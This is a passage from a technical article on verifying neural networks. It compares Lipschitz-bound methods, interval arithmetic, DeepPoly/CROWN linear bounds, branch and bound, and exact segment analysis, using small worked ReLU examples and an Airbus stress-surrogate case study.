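|---|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | 0.346 | 260.8 | 95.3 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 0.310 (0.07 s) | 191.7 (0.04 s) | 74.6 (0.19 s) |
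| LipSDP-Layer | 0.310 (210 s) | 190.5 (216 s) | no result in 15 minutes |
| ECLipsE | 0.276 (36 s) | 137.4 (28 s) | 57.7 (189 s) |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 0.276 (789 s) | 137.0 (499 s) | no result in 15 minutes |

ECLipsE's bounds are almost as tight as LipSDP-Neuron's, and it runs around 20 times faster. In these three networks, the best bound is between 20% and 47% lower than the plain product. Nobody knows the networks' true constants, so we can't tell from the table how loose the bounds still are. Xu and Sivaranjani also tested an older method, CPLip, whose bounds are almost exactly half of LipSDP-Layer's in every network, whatever its depth. This suggests a stray factor of 2 rather than a tighter bound.

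Wide layers remain a problem. On 50-layer networks, ECLipsE took more than 30 minutes once each layer had 300 neurons, while ECLipsE-Fast took under 16 seconds with 1,000 neurons per layer. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes the LipSDP family as much less scalable than multiplying norms.

### Exact values from ReLU patterns

An exact method has to use the biases as well. In a ReLU network, the slope at an input depends only on which neurons are active there, that is, which ones receive a positive number. The Lipschitz constant is the largest slope among the patterns of active neurons that some allowed input actually produces. The ramp network has two neurons and therefore four conceivable patterns:

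| ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 1) | Where it occurs | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x < 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 0 < x < 1 | 1 |
| on | on | x > 1 | 0 |
| off | on | nowhere, since x would have to be below 0 and above 1 | −1 |

The bump network has five neurons and therefore 32 conceivable patterns of active and inactive neurons, but its five kinks divide the line into only six pieces, with slopes 0, 1, 21, −19, 1 and 0. The largest slope is therefore 21. The pattern with slope 41, which LipSDP could not exclude, cannot occur because x would have to be both above 0.6 and below 0.5.

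Listing all patterns is hopeless for larger networks, because n neurons have 2ⁿ of them. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, instead turn the search into a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Their method, LipMIP, gives each neuron a switch a that is 0 or 1. If the neuron's value z before ReLU is known to lie between l < 0 and u > 0, the constraint

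l·(1 − a) ≤ z ≤ u·a

allows the switch to be on only when z ≥ 0 and off only when z ≤ 0. Further linear constraints reproduce the chain rule, so that the slope passes through a neuron whose switch is on and vanishes where it is off. A solver then maximizes the size of the gradient over all inputs in a bounded region and all switch settings that fit them. What counts as size depends on how one measures distance. If distance means the largest change in any single input, the size is the sum of the absolute slopes along all the inputs.

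The chain rule can give the wrong slope at a kink. Jordan and Dimakis give the example of 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals x everywhere and so has a slope of 1. PyTorch takes the slope of ReLU at 0 to be 0, so it returns a slope of 2 for this function at x = 0. The two neurons in this example have their kinks at the same point. Jordan and Dimakis prove that the chain rule is safe for networks without such coincidences, and that, with probability 1, a network with randomly drawn weights and biases has none.

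The worst-case running time grows exponentially, but a user can stop the solver at any moment and still get a valid upper limit. Since LipMIP gives the true constant, Jordan and Dimakis could also measure how far off other methods were. They used a network with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 neurons, which tells handwritten 1s from 7s, and measured its constant within 0.1 of given images. They also tested a network with ten inputs and hidden layers of 20, 30 and 20 neurons, over a whole unit cube of inputs. The errors are relative to the true constant:

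| Method | What it returns | Error, digits | Time, digits | Error, unit cube | Time, unit cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sampled slope | lower limit | −42% | 0.33 s | −33% | 0.30 s |
| CLEVER | estimate | −37% | 21 s | +28% | 1.8 s |
| LipMIP | exact value | 0 | 69 s | 0 | 39 s |
| LipLP | upper limit | +39% | 0.23 s | +362% | 0.03 s |
| FastLip | upper limit | +63% | 0.002 s | +388% | 0.001 s |
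| LipSDP | upper limit | +114% | 21 s | +39% | 2.7 s |
| SeqLip | estimate | +120% | 0.02 s | +99% | 0.02 s |
| Product of norms | upper limit | +213% | under 0.001 s | +997% | under 0.001 s |

LipLP is LipMIP with switches that may take any value between 0 and 1, and FastLip computes simple lower and upper limits on the slopes. Both do well near a single image, where most neurons cannot change state, but do badly over the whole cube, where most neurons can. LipSDP does better on the cube, even though it is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it computes a global constant for straight-line distance, while the true values here are local constants for a different distance.

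LipMIP scales poorly. In a later experiment by Shi and colleagues, it took 16 seconds on a network with 32 neurons in each hidden layer. With 64 neurons per layer, it had not finished after 1,000 seconds, and its upper bound at that point was 103, looser than the 33 given by the plain product of norms. *LipBaB* (2021) instead uses branch and bound and computes exact constants for more distance measures, but it also timed out on the larger networks in that experiment.

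### Constants for a single box

The experiment with digits needed a constant that holds only near one image. Such a local Lipschitz constant limits the slope between any two inputs in a given box. It can be far smaller than the global constant, which has to limit the slope everywhere, including where the network is steepest. For example, the bump network has a global constant of 21 but a local constant of 1 between x = 0.7 and x = 0.9. An error bound around a data point needs K_net only for the inputs between that point and x, so a local constant is enough.

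A box also makes the calculation easier, because many neurons stay on or stay off throughout it. Between 0.7 and 0.9, four of the bump network's neurons are always on and ReLU(x − 1) is always off, so the slope is exactly 1 + 20 − 40 + 20 = 1 and no optimization is necessary.

Shi and colleagues turned this into a method for larger networks. They first use bound propagation to compute lower and upper limits on the value each neuron receives anywhere in the box. A neuron whose lower limit is above 0 has slope 1 throughout the box, and one whose upper limit is below 0 has slope 0. The slope of any other neuron is only known to lie between 0 and 1. The method then works backwards from the output, computing limits on the slopes layer by layer. When it reaches the input, it has limits on every entry of the Jacobian, the table of slopes of each output with respect to each input. It uses these to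 compute a limit on the local constant.

Undecided neurons cause the looseness. On the box from 0.45 to 0.65, the bump network's neurons ReLU(x − 0.5) and ReLU(x − 0.6) are undecided. The method treats them as independent, which gives a slope range of −19 to 41, so it proves only a limit of 41. Branch and bound considers the two states of ReLU(x − 0.5) separately. With the neuron off, x is below 0.5, so ReLU(x − 0.6) is also off and the slope is 21. With it on, the slope lies between −19 and 1. The limit therefore drops to 21, which is exact.

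In deeper networks, the slope J that arrives at an undecided neuron from the layers above can be uncertain too. Suppose it lies between −1.5 and 1.5. Passing through the neuron turns J into a value between 0 and J. *RecurJac* (2018), an earlier method, bounds this result only by the constants −1.5 and 1.5. Shi and colleagues bound it by two straight lines, 0.5·J − 0.75 and 0.5·J + 0.75, and prove that no other pair of straight lines is tighter. If J is −1.5, the upper line limits the result to 0, while the constant limit still allows 1.5. The lines also preserve the connection between J and the result, so contributions that cancel in the real network can partly cancel in the bound.

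They tested the method around the first 100 test images of MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and TinyImageNet (somewhat larger photographs). The table gives average limits on the local constant. The times are for the method of Shi and colleagues, and the values in brackets include branch and bound.

| Network | Product of norms | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues | Time in seconds |
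|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 fully connected layers | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 (397) | 5 (52) |
| MNIST, 4 layers, convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 (5,459) | 8 (60) |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers, convolutional | 1,707,253 | 79,275 | 18,638 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers, convolutional | 365,293,440 | 12,502,332 | 1,049,448 | 30 |
| TinyImageNet, 4 layers, convolutional | 1,512,185 | 24,032 | 4,557 | 95 |
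| TinyImageNet, 6 layers, convolutional | 87,148,664 | 714,189 | 25,096 | 137 |

For the six-layer TinyImageNet network, the limit is about 3,500 times lower than the product of norms. The limits are still very large. A constant of about a million guarantees only that a score changes by at most about 1,000 when every pixel changes by 0.001. The true local constants may be much smaller, but LipMIP and LipBaB returned no valid limit even for the convolutional MNIST network, so there is nothing to compare with.

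Limits on the Jacobian can also prove that an output rises or falls as an input changes. Shi and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether a person has a high income. For each of 100 people, they let one feature vary over its whole range and kept the others fixed. If the lower limit on the slope is positive over that range, the network's confidence in a high income always rises with that feature. They proved this for 98 of the people when varying weekly working hours and for 40 when varying age.

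Local information can improve semidefinite programming too. Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, added a test that can confirm when a computed upper limit is exact. For networks with hundreds of ReLUs, their programs are too large to solve, so they first construct a smaller network that behaves identically near the chosen input.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) gives each neuron its own slope range in the LipSDP condition, instead of the general range from 0 to 1. It works through the network layer by layer, using the results so far to narrow the ranges in the next layer. When the region is small enough, the bound comes close to the size of the Jacobian at the region's centre, and no valid bound can be smaller than this. The method's computation time grows linearly with the number of layers. Xu and Sivaranjani describe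 LipSDP's computation time as exponential in depth in this paper, although their 2024 derivation gives the fourth power of depth.

### Why sampled slopes prove nothing

A much simpler approach is to compute the network's slope at many random inputs. Like the estimate of K_target from data points, the largest slope found can be lower than the true maximum but never higher. It is still useful for checking an upper limit from another method, because if the two are close, both must be close to the true maximum.

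Weng, Zhang and colleagues introduced the CLEVER score in 2018 to correct the underestimate statistically. It takes the largest slope from each of many random batches, fits an extreme-value distribution to these maxima, and uses the fit to estimate the largest slope that could occur. In Jordan and Dimakis's tests, the estimate was 37% too low for the digit network and 28% too high for the other one. If K_net is 37% too low, the network's error could exceed the resulting bound.

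Extrapolating from sampled slopes can fail badly when a network is steep only in a rarely sampled region. If the bump network's spike is narrowed to t = 0.0001, a thousand random inputs will usually miss it. Every sampled slope is then exactly 1, and the fitted distribution contains no information about the spike, which raises the true constant to 20,001.

SeqLip, the other estimate in the table of errors, has a similar weakness for a different reason. It splits the network into simpler parts and searches greedily for the worst pattern of slopes in each. Fazlyab and colleagues point out that this search may miss the worst pattern and return a number below the true constant.

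### Self-attention has no global constant

*Lipschitz Thinking* sets aside attention layers, which may have no global Lipschitz constant to compute. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, a self-attention layer takes a list of tokens, each represented by a vector, and replaces each vector with a weighted average of all the vectors. To get the weights, the layer computes dot products between tokens, applies an exponential function to make them positive, and divides the results so that they add up to 1. Kim and colleagues proved in 2021 that this standard form of self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when the inputs are unrestricted.

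A small example shows the reason. Take three tokens that are single numbers, s, c and −c, and set all the layer's trained weights to 1. The new value of the first token is

[s·exp(s²) + c·exp(sc) − c·exp(−sc)] / [exp(s²) + exp(sc) + exp(−sc)].

At s = 0 this equals 0, and its slope with respect to s is (1 + 2c²)/3. The slope is 67 for c = 10 and 6,667 for c = 100, and it grows without limit as c does. With a larger c, a small change in s shifts the averaging weights more, and the values that the layer averages lie further apart. A ReLU network's slope cannot grow without limit, because the network has finitely many patterns of active neurons and each pattern has a fixed slope.

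If every token in the example is limited to values between −10 and 10, the slope has a largest value, so a finite local constant exists. Bounding the slope of a network with standard self-attention therefore requires first limiting the token values.

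## Bounding the output over a region of inputs

A slope limit restricts the output indirectly, through the distance between two inputs. A verifier can also bound the output over a box directly, by computing two numbers l and u such that l ≤ f(x) ≤ u for every x in the box. The interval [l, u] is an enclosure of the outputs, and the outputs for any two inputs in the box differ by at most its width, u − l. For local stability at the centre x₀ of the box, δ can be smaller than u − l. Running the network gives f(x₀), so δ only has to be the larger of u − f(x₀) and f(x₀) − l.

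The ramp network g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) outputs every value from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2, so the tightest enclosure of its output is [0, 1].

### Interval arithmetic

The fastest way to compute an enclosure is to push the whole box through the network, using intervals in place of numbers. Adding [a, b] and [c, d] gives [a + c, b + d]. Multiplying an interval by a number scales both ends, and swaps them if the number is negative. ReLU never decreases, so applying it to each end gives the new interval. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

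For the ramp network on [0, 2], the steps are:

- ReLU(x) lies in [0, 2].
- x − 1 lies in [−1, 1], so ReLU(x − 1) lies in [0, 1].
- The difference lies in [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2].

This enclosure is three times as wide as it needs to be. An output of 2 would require both ReLU(x) = 2, which holds only at x = 2, and ReLU(x − 1) = 0, which holds only for x ≤ 1. Interval arithmetic still includes 2 because it treats the two neurons' inputs as independent, although both receive the same x. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives the smallest example of this loss of precision. For x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic encloses x − x in [−1, 1], although the result is always 0.

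Large weights of opposite sign make the bounds from interval arithmetic much looser. On the input interval [0, 1], interval arithmetic bounds the bump network's output within [−20, 21], while the true range is [0, 2.5].

Smaller boxes give narrower enclosures. If a box has width w, each of the bump network's five hidden neurons varies by at most w, and the absolute values of the output weights add up to 82, so the enclosure is never wider than 82w. For a box of width 0.001, interval arithmetic limits the output change to 0.082, whereas the true slope limit of 21 would give 0.021. Covering a whole input space takes many boxes this small.

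### The same function in a better form

The width of the enclosure depends on how the network computes its function, as well as on the function itself. The ramp network's function can also be written as

1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

For x in [0, 2], the inner ReLU's output lies in [0, 2], so 1 minus that output lies in [−1, 1]. The outer ReLU maps this interval to [0, 1], and subtracting from 1 gives [0, 1] again. The enclosure is now exact because x enters the calculation only once. Baader and colleagues make the same point with two networks that compute the same ramp, which falls from 1 to 0. On [0, 1], interval arithmetic gives [0, 1.5] for one network and the exact [0, 1] for the other.

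They then proved that for every continuous function on a closed, bounded region and every tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network with the following property. On any box in the region, the output bounds that interval arithmetic computes for the network extend past the function's true range by at most δ at either end. A box may consist of a single point, so the network also approximates the function to within δ.

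The construction cuts the function's range into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and builds a small network for each slice. Each network ends in the clipping function 1 − ReLU(1 − z), which stops its interval from growing beyond the height of the slice. For any box, most slices are certainly full or certainly empty. At most two slices, with a combined height of δ, are in doubt at each end of the range.

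The theorem gives no training method, and Baader and colleagues leave the necessary size of the network to later work. Their construction could be enormous, because each slice network is a sum of bumps, with up to one bump for every box whose corners lie on a grid. A grid with ten cells along each of five axes contains 55⁵ such boxes, or about 500 million.

Two years later, the same three researchers published a result that seems to contradict this one. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, considered three training points, at x = −2, 0 and 2, where the sign of the output should be negative, positive and negative. The points are 2 apart, so one can require the correct sign at every input within ε of each point for any ε below 1. A suitable network is

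c(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

which equals 1 − |x| and has the correct sign for every such ε. Interval arithmetic cannot confirm all of this. Between −ε and ε, each ReLU lies in [0, ε], so the enclosure is [1 − 2ε, 1]. The lower end is positive only if ε is below 0.5, whereas the network's actual output never falls below 1 − ε.

Their theorem is that no ReLU network, whatever its depth or shape, lets interval arithmetic prove the correct signs for every ε below 1. Suppose one did. Its output would be negative just to the left of −1 and positive just to the right, so by continuity it would be 0 at −1, and likewise at 1. Mirman and colleagues prove that if a ReLU network gives the same output at two inputs, then some box strictly between them has an interval arithmetic enclosure containing that output. Here, some box [a, b] with −1 < a ≤ b < 1 has an enclosure containing 0. For some ε below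 1, the box from −ε to ε contains [a, b]. Enlarging a box never removes values from its enclosure, so the enclosure still contains 0 and the proof fails at that ε. For c(x), the box from −0.5 to 0.5 has the enclosure [0, 1], which contains 0.

The two theorems are consistent because the proof can succeed at any radius below 1 with a network chosen for that radius, but no single network works for all of them. For example, at radius ε = 0.99, the function 1 − |x| is at least 0.01 everywhere within the radius of x = 0. Applied to this function with δ = 0.005, the 2019 theorem gives a network whose enclosure stays at or above 0.005 there, so the proof succeeds. The same reasoning covers the outer two points. For that network, however, the proof fails at some radius even closer to 1.

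On the CIFAR-10 image classification dataset, the best provable accuracy under small perturbations was about 60% at the time, while the best ordinary accuracy was more than 95%. Mirman and colleagues presented their result as an explanation for this gap. The three-point theorem only weakly supports that explanation, because it only rules out proofs at radii that come arbitrarily close to the decision boundary, while practical tests use a fixed and usually small radius.

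Their theorem about networks with one hidden layer is more relevant, since it applies at a fixed radius α. It concerns points spaced 2 apart whose outputs alternate between −1 and 1. If there are at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 such points, interval arithmetic cannot prove for any network with one hidden layer that the output has the correct sign within α of every point. With α = 0.5, this happens at nine points. One-hidden-layer networks with the correct signs exist, so the limitation comes from the proof method. The 2019 construction avoids it by using more layers.

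Mirman and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems also do not apply to neurons that compute |x| directly. With such a neuron, interval arithmetic gives exact bounds on 1 − |x|. In preliminary experiments, however, these neurons made networks no easier to train or verify.

### Linear bounds: DeepPoly and CROWN

A verifier can keep more information instead of changing the network. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) explains that DeepPoly, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues introduced in 2019, stores four bounds for each neuron. Two are numbers, as in interval arithmetic, and the other two are linear expressions in earlier neurons that bound the neuron's value from below and above. For a weighted sum, both expressions are the sum itself, so this step loses no information.

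The approximation comes in at ReLU. Let z be the number a neuron receives and suppose that z lies between l and u. Neurons that stay on or stay off throughout the box need no approximation. For an undecided neuron, where l < 0 < u, two straight lines enclose the graph:

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, which lies below the line between those points. The lower line passes through the kink and stays at or below the graph for any slope α from 0 to 1.

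In the ramp network on [0, 2], ReLU(x) = x throughout, because x is never negative. The neuron ReLU(x − 1) receives values from −1 to 1, so

α·(x − 1) ≤ ReLU(x − 1) ≤ x/2.

DeepPoly now works backwards from the output, a step called back-substitution. To get an upper limit, it replaces each neuron with a positive weight by that neuron's upper expression and each neuron with a negative weight by its lower expression. For a lower limit it does the opposite. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) describes the same rule for networks of any depth, where the replacement continues layer by layer until only inputs remain. In the ramp network, one step is enough:

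x/2 ≤ g(x) ≤ x − α·(x − 1) = (1 − α)·x + α

We use the limits of the box only at this point. Over [0, 2], the lower expression is at least 0 and the upper one is at most 2 − α. The enclosure is therefore [0, 2] if α = 0, and exactly [0, 1] if α = 1. The lower limit is better than the −1 from interval arithmetic because the terms in x partly cancel before we evaluate them numerically.

DeepZ, an earlier method by the same group, encloses ReLU between two parallel lines. In this example, that corresponds to α = 0.5 and gives the enclosure [0, 1.5]. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) covers both methods and reports that later work made DeepPoly up to 170 times faster, allowing it to analyse networks with up to 967,000 neurons.

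Zhang, Weng and colleagues published CROWN in 2018. For ReLU networks, it is essentially the same method as DeepPoly. Both set α to 0 or 1, whichever makes the area between the two lines smaller. The area is u·(u − l)/2 for α = 0 and −l·(u − l)/2 for α = 1, so α is 1 when u is larger than −l.

In the ramp example the two areas are equal, so the rule does not favor the α that gives the exact answer. On the slightly smaller box [0, 1.8], ReLU(x − 1) receives values from −1 to 0.8, and the rule wrongly sets α = 0, which gives an upper limit of 1.8. Setting α = 1 would give exactly 1. The rule is based on a single neuron and does not account for how the rest of the network uses that neuron's value.

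α-CROWN, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, searches for the best slopes instead. It gives each undecided neuron its own α and adjusts them all by gradient steps, much as training adjusts weights, to make the final limit as tight as possible. Every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid limit, so the search can stop at any time without endangering the proof.

The best slope can lie strictly between 0 and 1. For the bump network on [0, 1], back-substitution gives

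h(x) ≤ 21x − 40α·(x − 0.5).

The upper limit is 21 for α = 0 and 20 for α = 1. At α = 0.525 the terms in x cancel and the limit falls to 10.5, which is still far above the true maximum of 2.5. A better slope cannot close this gap. Even a method that uses the lower lines for α = 0 and α = 1 together gets 10.5, because the upper lines allow ReLU(x − 0.4) and ReLU(x − 0.6) to be much larger than they are at x = 0.5.

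How loose the lines are depends on l and u. The gap between ReLU and its upper line is widest at the kink, where it is −l·u/(u − l). This is 0.5 for inputs from −1 to 1 and 0.05 for inputs from −0.1 to 0.1. Loose limits in an early layer therefore lead to loose lines in later layers. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) reports the same dependence for the nonlinear steps in networks that process speech. In *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation and its Application* (2019), first cutting the input region into smaller pieces improved DeepPoly's results.

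### Complete methods: splitting into cases

When an enclosure is too wide to decide a property, complete methods consider an undecided neuron's two states separately.

Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, splits on a neuron only when necessary. It searches for a counterexample using an extension of the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear constraints. Each ReLU has a variable z for its input and a variable a for its output. At first, Reluplex requires only a ≥ 0, not a = ReLU(z). Simplex finds values that satisfy all the linear constraints, and Reluplex then looks for a pair with a ≠ ReLU(z) and corrects it. The correction may violate a linear constraint, which simplex then repairs. If the same pair repeatedly needs correcting, Reluplex splits on that neuron.

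To prove that the ramp network's output stays below 1.1 on [0, 2], a simplified run searches for an input where the output is at least 1.1. Simplex might return x = 1.1 with a = 0 for the neuron ReLU(x − 1), which makes the output 1.1. But this neuron receives 0.1, so a should be 0.1, and correcting it lowers the output to 1. Simplex can restore 1.1 by moving x to 1.2, but then a should be 0.2, and so on. Splitting into two cases, neuron off and neuron on, ends these repeated corrections. If the neuron is off, the output equals x, which is at most 1. If it is on, the output is x − (x − 1) = 1. The output therefore never reaches 1.1, which proves the bound.

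A mixed-integer program hands the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. LipMIP used switches of this kind to find the steepest slope, and here they describe the output. For a neuron with l < 0 < u, the encoding has a switch s that is 0 or 1 and four linear constraints:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·s, a ≤ z − l·(1 − s)

With s = 1, the second and fourth constraints force a = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. With s = 0, the first and third force a = 0, and the second requires z ≤ 0. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) calls this the big-M encoding. It is exact, but how fast it can be solved depends on l and u. Solvers begin by letting s take any value between 0 and 1, which reduces the constraints to a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and the upper line from DeepPoly. Tighter limits on z bring this relaxation closer to the exact ReLU, and a neuron that is always on or always off needs no switch.

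Branch and bound combines the splits with fast linear bounds. The verifier keeps a list of cases and computes an upper limit on the output for each. If the limit is low enough, the case is finished. Otherwise the verifier splits one more neuron and bounds the two new cases. It also runs the network on inputs that seem likely to violate the property, since one violation ends the search.

Take the bump network on [0, 1] and the claim that its output stays below 3. The best linear bound was 10.5, so the claim is undecided. Now split on ReLU(x − 0.5):

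- **Off.** Here x ≤ 0.5, so ReLU(x − 0.6) is off too. ReLU(x − 0.4) receives values from −0.4 to 0.1, and its upper line is 0.2x. Therefore h(x) ≤ x + 20 × 0.2x = 5x, which is at most 2.5.
- **On.** Here x ≥ 0.5, so ReLU(x − 0.4) is on too. ReLU(x − 0.6) receives values from −0.1 to 0.4, and its upper line is 0.8·(x − 0.5). Therefore h(x) ≤ x + 20·(x − 0.4) − 40·(x − 0.5) + 16·(x − 0.5) = 4 − 3x, which is at most 2.5.

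One split lowered the limit from 10.5 to the true maximum of 2.5 and proved the claim. Most of the improvement comes from the other two neurons in the spike. The split either fixes their state or narrows the range of their inputs, which tightens their upper lines.

The choice of neuron affects how many splits the proof needs. If the verifier splits on ReLU(x − 0.4) first, the off case is easy because the output is just x. But in the on case, x ranges from 0.4 to 1, both remaining neurons in the spike are undecided, and even the best slope gives a limit of about 3.83, so proving the claim takes at least one more split. In a large network, a poor splitting order can multiply the number of cases, which in the worst case doubles with every undecided neuron.

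With one input, the condition x ≤ 0.5 makes the box smaller. In deeper networks, the condition that a hidden neuron is off usually cuts across the box at an angle, so the remaining region is not a box. β-CROWN (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) includes such conditions in the linear bounds. If z ≤ 0 in the current case, then −β·z is at least 0 for any β ≥ 0, so adding it to an upper limit keeps the limit valid. In the off case above, if the verifier keeps the old box and the old upper lines, it has h(x) ≤ 21x, which is at most 21 on [0, 1]. Adding β·(0.5 − x) with β = 21 lowers this limit to 10.5, and recomputing the other neurons' ranges lowers it to 2.5.

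α,β-CROWN, which has won the field's yearly competition several times, optimizes the slopes α and the multipliers β together. It bounds many cases in parallel on graphics processors, which suit this kind of calculation much better than they suit the simplex method.

### A surrogate for stress on an aircraft part

Airbus has used these methods on a network meant to help plan aircraft maintenance. Maintenance schedules usually assume that all aircraft in a fleet have similar flight histories, and they allow for the worst case. A schedule for an individual aircraft would have to be based on the stresses its parts have actually sustained, but the physical simulations that calculate them are too slow for routine use. Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024), in *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, verified research prototypes of a surrogate network that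 predicts 81 stresses from 216 loads. The prototypes have two hidden layers of 165 ReLU neurons each.

The property is a version of local stability with tolerances that depend on the values. At a test point x, each load may vary by up to 5% of its own size, which gives a box with 216 different widths. Each predicted stress fᵢ must then stay within these limits:

- If |fᵢ(x)| ≤ 10, it may change by at most 1.
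- If |fᵢ(x)| > 10, it may change by at most 5% of |fᵢ(x)|.

Ducoffe and colleagues call this the "bow tie", after the shape of the allowed region. They chose the numbers with the help of structural engineers. Just above a predicted stress of 10, the allowed change drops from 1 to 0.5, and it does not return to 1 until the predicted stress reaches 20. In their experiments, most violations occurred above 10. A test point counts as stable only if all 81 outputs stay within their limits over the whole box.

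Airbus had previously tested stability by sampling random inputs around each point. With 216 loads this covers almost nothing, since a box in 216 dimensions has about 10⁶⁵ corners. The new procedure has three stages:

1. An adversarial attack called projected gradient descent takes 20 steps through the box, trying to push an output beyond its limits. If it succeeds, the point is unstable.
2. CROWN bounds all outputs over the box for the points that remain. If every bound obeys the limits, the point is stable.
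3. A mixed-integer program decides the rest. It has two yes-or-no variables for each output, one for each limit, and requires at least one violation. If the solver finds no solution, the point is stable.

All three stages concern the same quantity, which Ducoffe's talk defines as the largest amount by which any output exceeds its limits anywhere in the box. The point is stable exactly when this maximum is not positive. The attack gives only a lower bound on the maximum, and CROWN only an upper bound. The mixed-integer program determines whether it is positive.

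The team ran the procedure on 1,000 test points, using a computer with an Apple M2 Pro processor. The table compares two networks that differ in how many epochs, or passes through the training data, they were given:

| | 2 epochs | 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable, found by the attack | 442 | 448 |
| Stable, proved by CROWN | 554 | 529 |
| Stable, proved by the mixed-integer program | 4 | 23 |
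| Undecided | 0 | 0 |
| Time for all three stages | 16.6 s | 320 s |
| Time for the mixed-integer program alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |

The procedure proved 55.8% of the points stable for one network and 55.2% for the other. Every remaining point had a real counterexample, so the percentages are low because the networks are unstable at those points, not because the bounds are loose. Training for longer did not make the network more stable, but it made verification harder. For the 500-epoch network, CROWN could not decide 23 points, and these took 307 of the 320 seconds.

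The attack also saved time, because the mixed-integer program is slow at finding counterexamples. Without the attack, CROWN and the mixed-integer program together took 267 seconds on the 2-epoch network, which was no faster than the mixed-integer program alone. The attack found every unstable point in these two networks, but Ducoffe and colleagues expect counterexamples to become harder to find, and verification to take longer, as the networks become more stable.

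According to Ducoffe, most of the 81 outputs were naturally robust and about 40% caused problems. A test point fails if even one output does, so the 55% figure is a poor measure of how stable a typical predicted stress is.

The proofs hold only inside the boxes around the stable test points. If even one load in a set differs by more than 5% from its value at every one of those points, the set lies outside all of the boxes. Ducoffe and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure does not establish stability over the whole range of inputs.

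## Checking every point on a line between two inputs

To check some of the inputs between the boxes around data points, one can join two data points with a straight segment and work out what the network does at every point on it. A segment has only one dimension, however many inputs the network has, so an exact answer is often feasible to compute. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) introduced an algorithm for this, ExactLine, in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*.

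### Cutting the segment where neurons switch

Let the segment run from input q to input r. Its points are q + α·(r − q), where α goes from 0 to 1. In the first layer, the value that a neuron receives changes at a constant rate along the segment, so it crosses zero at most once. If the neuron receives z_q at one end and z_r at the other, the crossing is at

α = z_q / (z_q − z_r).

ExactLine uses this formula layer by layer:

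1. Compute what every neuron in the layer receives at both ends of the segment.
2. If a neuron receives a negative value at one end and a positive value at the other, cut the segment where that value is zero.
3. Apply ReLU at the ends and at the cuts. No neuron switches on or off inside a piece, so the layer is affine there (a linear function plus a constant).
4. Treat each piece as a new segment and repeat the procedure for the next layer.

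Once the last layer has been processed, the whole network is affine on every piece. Its output moves in a straight line from one cut to the next, so the largest and smallest outputs on the segment must occur at cuts or at the two ends.

For the bump network between the training points 0 and 1, the five hidden neurons receive x, x − 1, x − 0.4, x − 0.5 and x − 0.6. The first two reach zero only at the ends. The other three give cuts at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and running the network at five inputs completes the analysis:

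| Piece | Output at its start | Output at its end | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 21 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.6 | −19 |
| 0.6 to 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

The peak is exactly 2.5 and the steepest slope is exactly 21. Narrowing the spike moves the cuts closer together without adding or hiding any, so ExactLine finds a spike of width 0.0002 as easily as one of width 0.2. If the target function is y(x) = x, the error is also affine on each piece, so the largest error must occur at a cut or an end of the line.

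A deeper layer can add cuts within these pieces. If we feed the output h(x) into one more neuron, ReLU(h(x) − 2), a new cut appears wherever h(x) − 2 crosses zero. On the piece from 0.4 to 0.5, h(x) − 2 rises from −1.6 to 0.5, so the cut is at x ≈ 0.476. The next piece gets one at x ≈ 0.526. The output exceeds 2 only between these two cuts.

The same idea can be used to find decision boundaries. If one class has the highest score at both ends of a piece, it has the highest score throughout, because the difference between any two scores is affine on that piece. If the label changes within a piece, solving a linear equation gives the exact point where it changes.

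### How many pieces there can be

The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of pieces. A layer of d ReLUs can cut each piece at most d times, making at most d + 1 pieces, so l such layers produce at most (d + 1)ˡ pieces. Sotoudeh and Thakur give the same order of growth, dˡ. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (2021) proves a similar limit, also exponential in depth, for networks with a single input.

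Some networks really do have exponentially many pieces. The function

2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5)

rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls back to 0 at x = 1. If its output goes into a second copy, the second copy runs through its whole rise and fall twice. Every further copy doubles the number of pieces, so 20 copies, with 40 neurons in total, have 2²⁰, or about a million. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) describes how Telgarsky used this construction to show that some small deep networks have no shallow equivalent of reasonable size.

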